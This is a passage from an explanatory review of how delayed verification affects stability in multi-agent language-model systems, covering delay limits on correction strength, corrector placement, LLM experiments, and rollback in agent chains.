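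The checker can use a stronger correction if it waits to see the effect of the last one. In the example, it could remove the whole error in round 3 and then send nothing until it has checked an estimate made after that correction. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an arbiter with such a wait, which manages two automatic controllers in a 5G network with simulated radio links. One controller reserves capacity for urgent traffic, and the other lowers the network's total capacity limit when capacity seems to go unused. Both controllers use simple rules instead of a language model, and they react to readings that are about 7 seconds old. After an initial settling period, the capacity limit moved by an average of 8.4 of the network's 51 units without the arbiter and by 0.4 with it.

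The arbiter made the controllers wait 8 seconds between changes to the same setting. But it also rejected changes that would have pushed the promised capacity over the limit, and these made up 98% of its 548 rejections. The experiment also didn't vary the delay, so it is weak evidence that waiting helps. *Large Language Models in the Loop* recommends a set-up in which the conventional controller makes quick corrections without waiting for the language model.

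### Agents that also listen to each other

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, extends the late correction to a network. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the revised version of September withdraws some of its earlier interpretations. In the model, agents move toward their neighbours' beliefs while a delayed check pulls them toward the truth. The error of agent i develops as

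eᵢ(t+1) = eᵢ(t) + η · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t)) − β · eᵢ(t−d) + η · gᵢ

Here Aᵢⱼ is how strongly agent j influences agent i, η sets how far agents move per round, and gᵢ is a constant push from faulty agents. Some agents, called correctors, have verified evidence and are always correct, so their error is 0. The push changes the level at which errors settle but not whether they settle.

Suppose two agents listen to each other and to one corrector, all with a weight of 1, and η is 0.1. Without the push, adding the two agents' equations gives an equation for the sum S of their errors, and subtracting them gives one for the difference D:

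S(t+1) = 0.9 · S(t) − β · S(t−d)

D(t+1) = 0.7 · D(t) − β · D(t−d)

Neither equation contains the other quantity, so each can be solved separately. In a larger network, the eigenvectors of the connection matrix replace the sum and the difference, and the error along each eigenvector follows an equation of the form x(t+1) = a·x(t) − β·x(t−d). This works because influence is mutual and the check has the same strength and delay for every agent.

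For a delay of two rounds, the limit on β is (√(a² + 4) − a)/2, which is 0.71 for the difference and 0.65 for the sum. The sum, which represents the shared error, sets the overall limit because discussion reduces disagreement but can't remove what both agents get wrong. As a approaches 1, the limit falls to the 0.618 in the table, so a β below 0.618 is safe for every pattern with a between 0 and 1.

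If messages take as long as the check, the combined pull of the discussion and the check has to stay below the limit. In the example, discussion and the corrector together reduce the difference by 0.3 of its value per round, so with a delay of two rounds β has to stay below 0.618 − 0.3 = 0.318. The message delay roughly halves the safe strength of the check, and disagreement now sets the limit. Slow discussion can make errors grow even without a check. In one of Itkin's examples, a pull of 0.74 with a delay of two rounds makes errors grow by about 5% per round, whereas the same pull without a delay would cut them to about a quarter of their size each round.

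The same total delay can have different effects depending on how it is split between messages and checks. With a discussion pull of 0.1 and a correction strength of 0.784, the errors die out if messages and checks each take one round, but grow if messages are immediate and checks take two rounds.

One-way influence can lower the limit further. If three agents form a ring in which each listens only to the one before it, and messages take two rounds to arrive, disagreements travel around the ring. Matsunaga's formula for such rotating patterns gives a limit on the pull of 0.416 instead of 0.618.

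### Where to place correctors

In the model, extra correctors never lower the limit on β if messages are immediate and agents move in small enough steps. Itkin gives a rule for choosing which agents to correct when the number of correctors is fixed. The rule treats a corrector as an extra pull toward the truth at one agent. It adds correctors one at a time, each where it most reduces coherence, a measure of how much random disturbances scatter the agents' errors. The total reduction is at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the largest possible with that number of correctors.

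In an example with 15 agents in three close groups, eight correctors chosen this way lowered coherence from 9.1 to 2.3. Choosing eight agents at random lowered it to 2.5 on average, and choosing them by their number of connections lowered it to 2.9. With eight correctors, the rule was therefore only slightly better than random selection, and counting connections was worse.

The guarantee covers only coherence. The calculation leaves out the delay, so the resulting system may still be unstable. The guarantee also doesn't cover the damage from agents that are always wrong in the same way. In a network of six agents, Itkin found two placements where the one with lower coherence had the larger expected squared error under constant pushes. Itkin has not tested the rule with language models.

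### Experiments with language models

In the first experiment, three agents estimated the answers to eight numeric questions, and a separate program with access to the right answers calculated the corrections. Each round, the program subtracted half of an agent's error from its estimate and suggested the result. The error came either from the current round or from five rounds earlier. The agents were prompted to follow the suggestions and their peers' estimates and to use no outside knowledge. The correction strength of 0.5 is well below the limit of 2 for an immediate correction but above the limit of 0.285 for a delay of five rounds.

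The error swung more when the delay was longer in five of the six models. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the error over time was 4.8 times as large. In those five models, the estimate was clearly too high at one time and clearly too low at another in 96% to 100% of runs with the long delay, compared with at most 4% without a delay. The sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, did this in 58% of runs with the delay and in none without it, but the increase in its swings could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

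These results come from an exploratory analysis of all runs. Itkin had planned to compare only runs in which the estimates moved noticeably, but for two models this never happened in the runs without a delay. Each run lasted only 22 rounds, and one cycle would take about 19 if an agent followed the suggestions exactly, so the runs are too short to show whether the swings keep growing. The main limitation is that the program imposed the rule, so the experiment shows that language models pass on a late correction signal, but not that a real fact-checker produces one.

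The second experiment was closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents running a Qwen3.8 model answered 400 factual questions over 48 rounds, while four other participants always gave wrong answers. Another copy of the model checked the agents' answers against a short piece of evidence, either immediately or five rounds late. Itkin measured how much the share of wrong answers varied over the second half of each run.

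But agents could also decline to answer, and a missing answer couldn't be scored as right or wrong. Only 18 of the 400 questions had complete scores with both delays, so Itkin calculated the smallest and largest effects that the unscored answers would allow. The delay could have changed the variation by −0.21 to +0.21 for the 200 questions from the PsiloQA collection, and by −0.14 to +0.13 for the 200 from TruthfulQA. The study therefore doesn't show whether the delay increased or decreased the variation.

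A later analysis counted missing answers as not wrong. By this measure, the delay changed the variation by 0.003 and 0.002, with 95% intervals that include zero and extend no further than 0.014. A large effect of this kind therefore seems unlikely in this set-up, although the measure does not capture swings between right answers and refusals. A language model judged many of the answers, without independent human review.

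The rule may not apply to fact-checking, for a simpler reason. In the model, each correction is a change, such as "lower the estimate by 5", which is right only for the state it was calculated from. A fact-checker often sends a target instead, such as "the company was founded in 1987". A target that arrives late is still right, and an agent that already holds it has nothing to change. We therefore expect late checks to cause swings mainly when corrections are relative, such as adjustments to order quantities or prices, or instructions to be more cautious.

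The error can still swing up and down if other agents keep pushing toward a wrong answer. Itkin gives an example with a delay of one round in which the error can't fall below zero but repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever. Whenever the check is responding to an earlier round that had no error, it sends no correction, and the error builds up again.

To show that ordinary fact-checking follows the rule, researchers would first have to measure β, for example from how far agents move after a single late correction. They could then predict the delay at which swings begin and test the prediction on questions where every answer gets a score. Near the limit, a cycle should last about 4d + 2 rounds. Random variation would be unlikely to produce that pattern at several delays. With a delay of five rounds, five cycles would take about 110 rounds. Runs without a checker would show how much the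 answers vary without corrections.

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) found that cooperation between language-model agents in a game first fell and then recovered as messages became slower. Comparing only two delays could miss such an effect or get its direction wrong, so experiments should also test more than two.

### Late corrections in a one-way chain

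The swings occur only in a loop, where each correction changes the estimate that the checker examines next. In a chain where every agent acts once, the agent that made the error has already finished, so a late correction can't make it overshoot. But if the check takes as long as the work of three agents, three agents will have used the wrong output by the time the check ends. The correction then reaches only the agents that have not yet acted, unless the system redoes the earlier work. A chain that runs every week becomes a loop if corrections from one run adjust the next.

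*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts later agents while a check of an earlier output is still running. If the check changes the output substantially, the system automatically discards everything that depended on it and restarts from the corrected version. Compared with waiting for every check, this cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49% on three benchmarks. The amount of wasted work depends on how often checks lead to a restart. If one check in five does, and five agents have run ahead each time, the system discards an average of one agent's work per check. For code and maths, the system's similarity scores couldn't show whether a change mattered, so it restarts after any change.

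A system that waits for visible symptoms may react too late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by single coding agents, in which each step builds on earlier ones. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, and by about step 12 it had passed the point after which it never recovered. The first visible sign typically came around step 16. A language model that read the runs as they unfolded flagged fewer than 9% of the failures before that point of no recovery.

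Redoing the work doesn't help if the wrong information remains. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of them, the system responded to the problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed the wrong information. The model classified 35 runs as fixable just by restoring the agent's earlier state. In 56 others, it traced the fault to the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often such repairs succeed. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes restoring the earlier state while keeping what the agent has learned since.

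Some actions cannot be undone. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives payments and sent messages as examples, and finds a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covers. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) instead looks for an action that makes up for the first, as a refund does for a payment, and reverses later actions before the ones they depended on. If no such action exists, the agent has to wait for the check before it acts.
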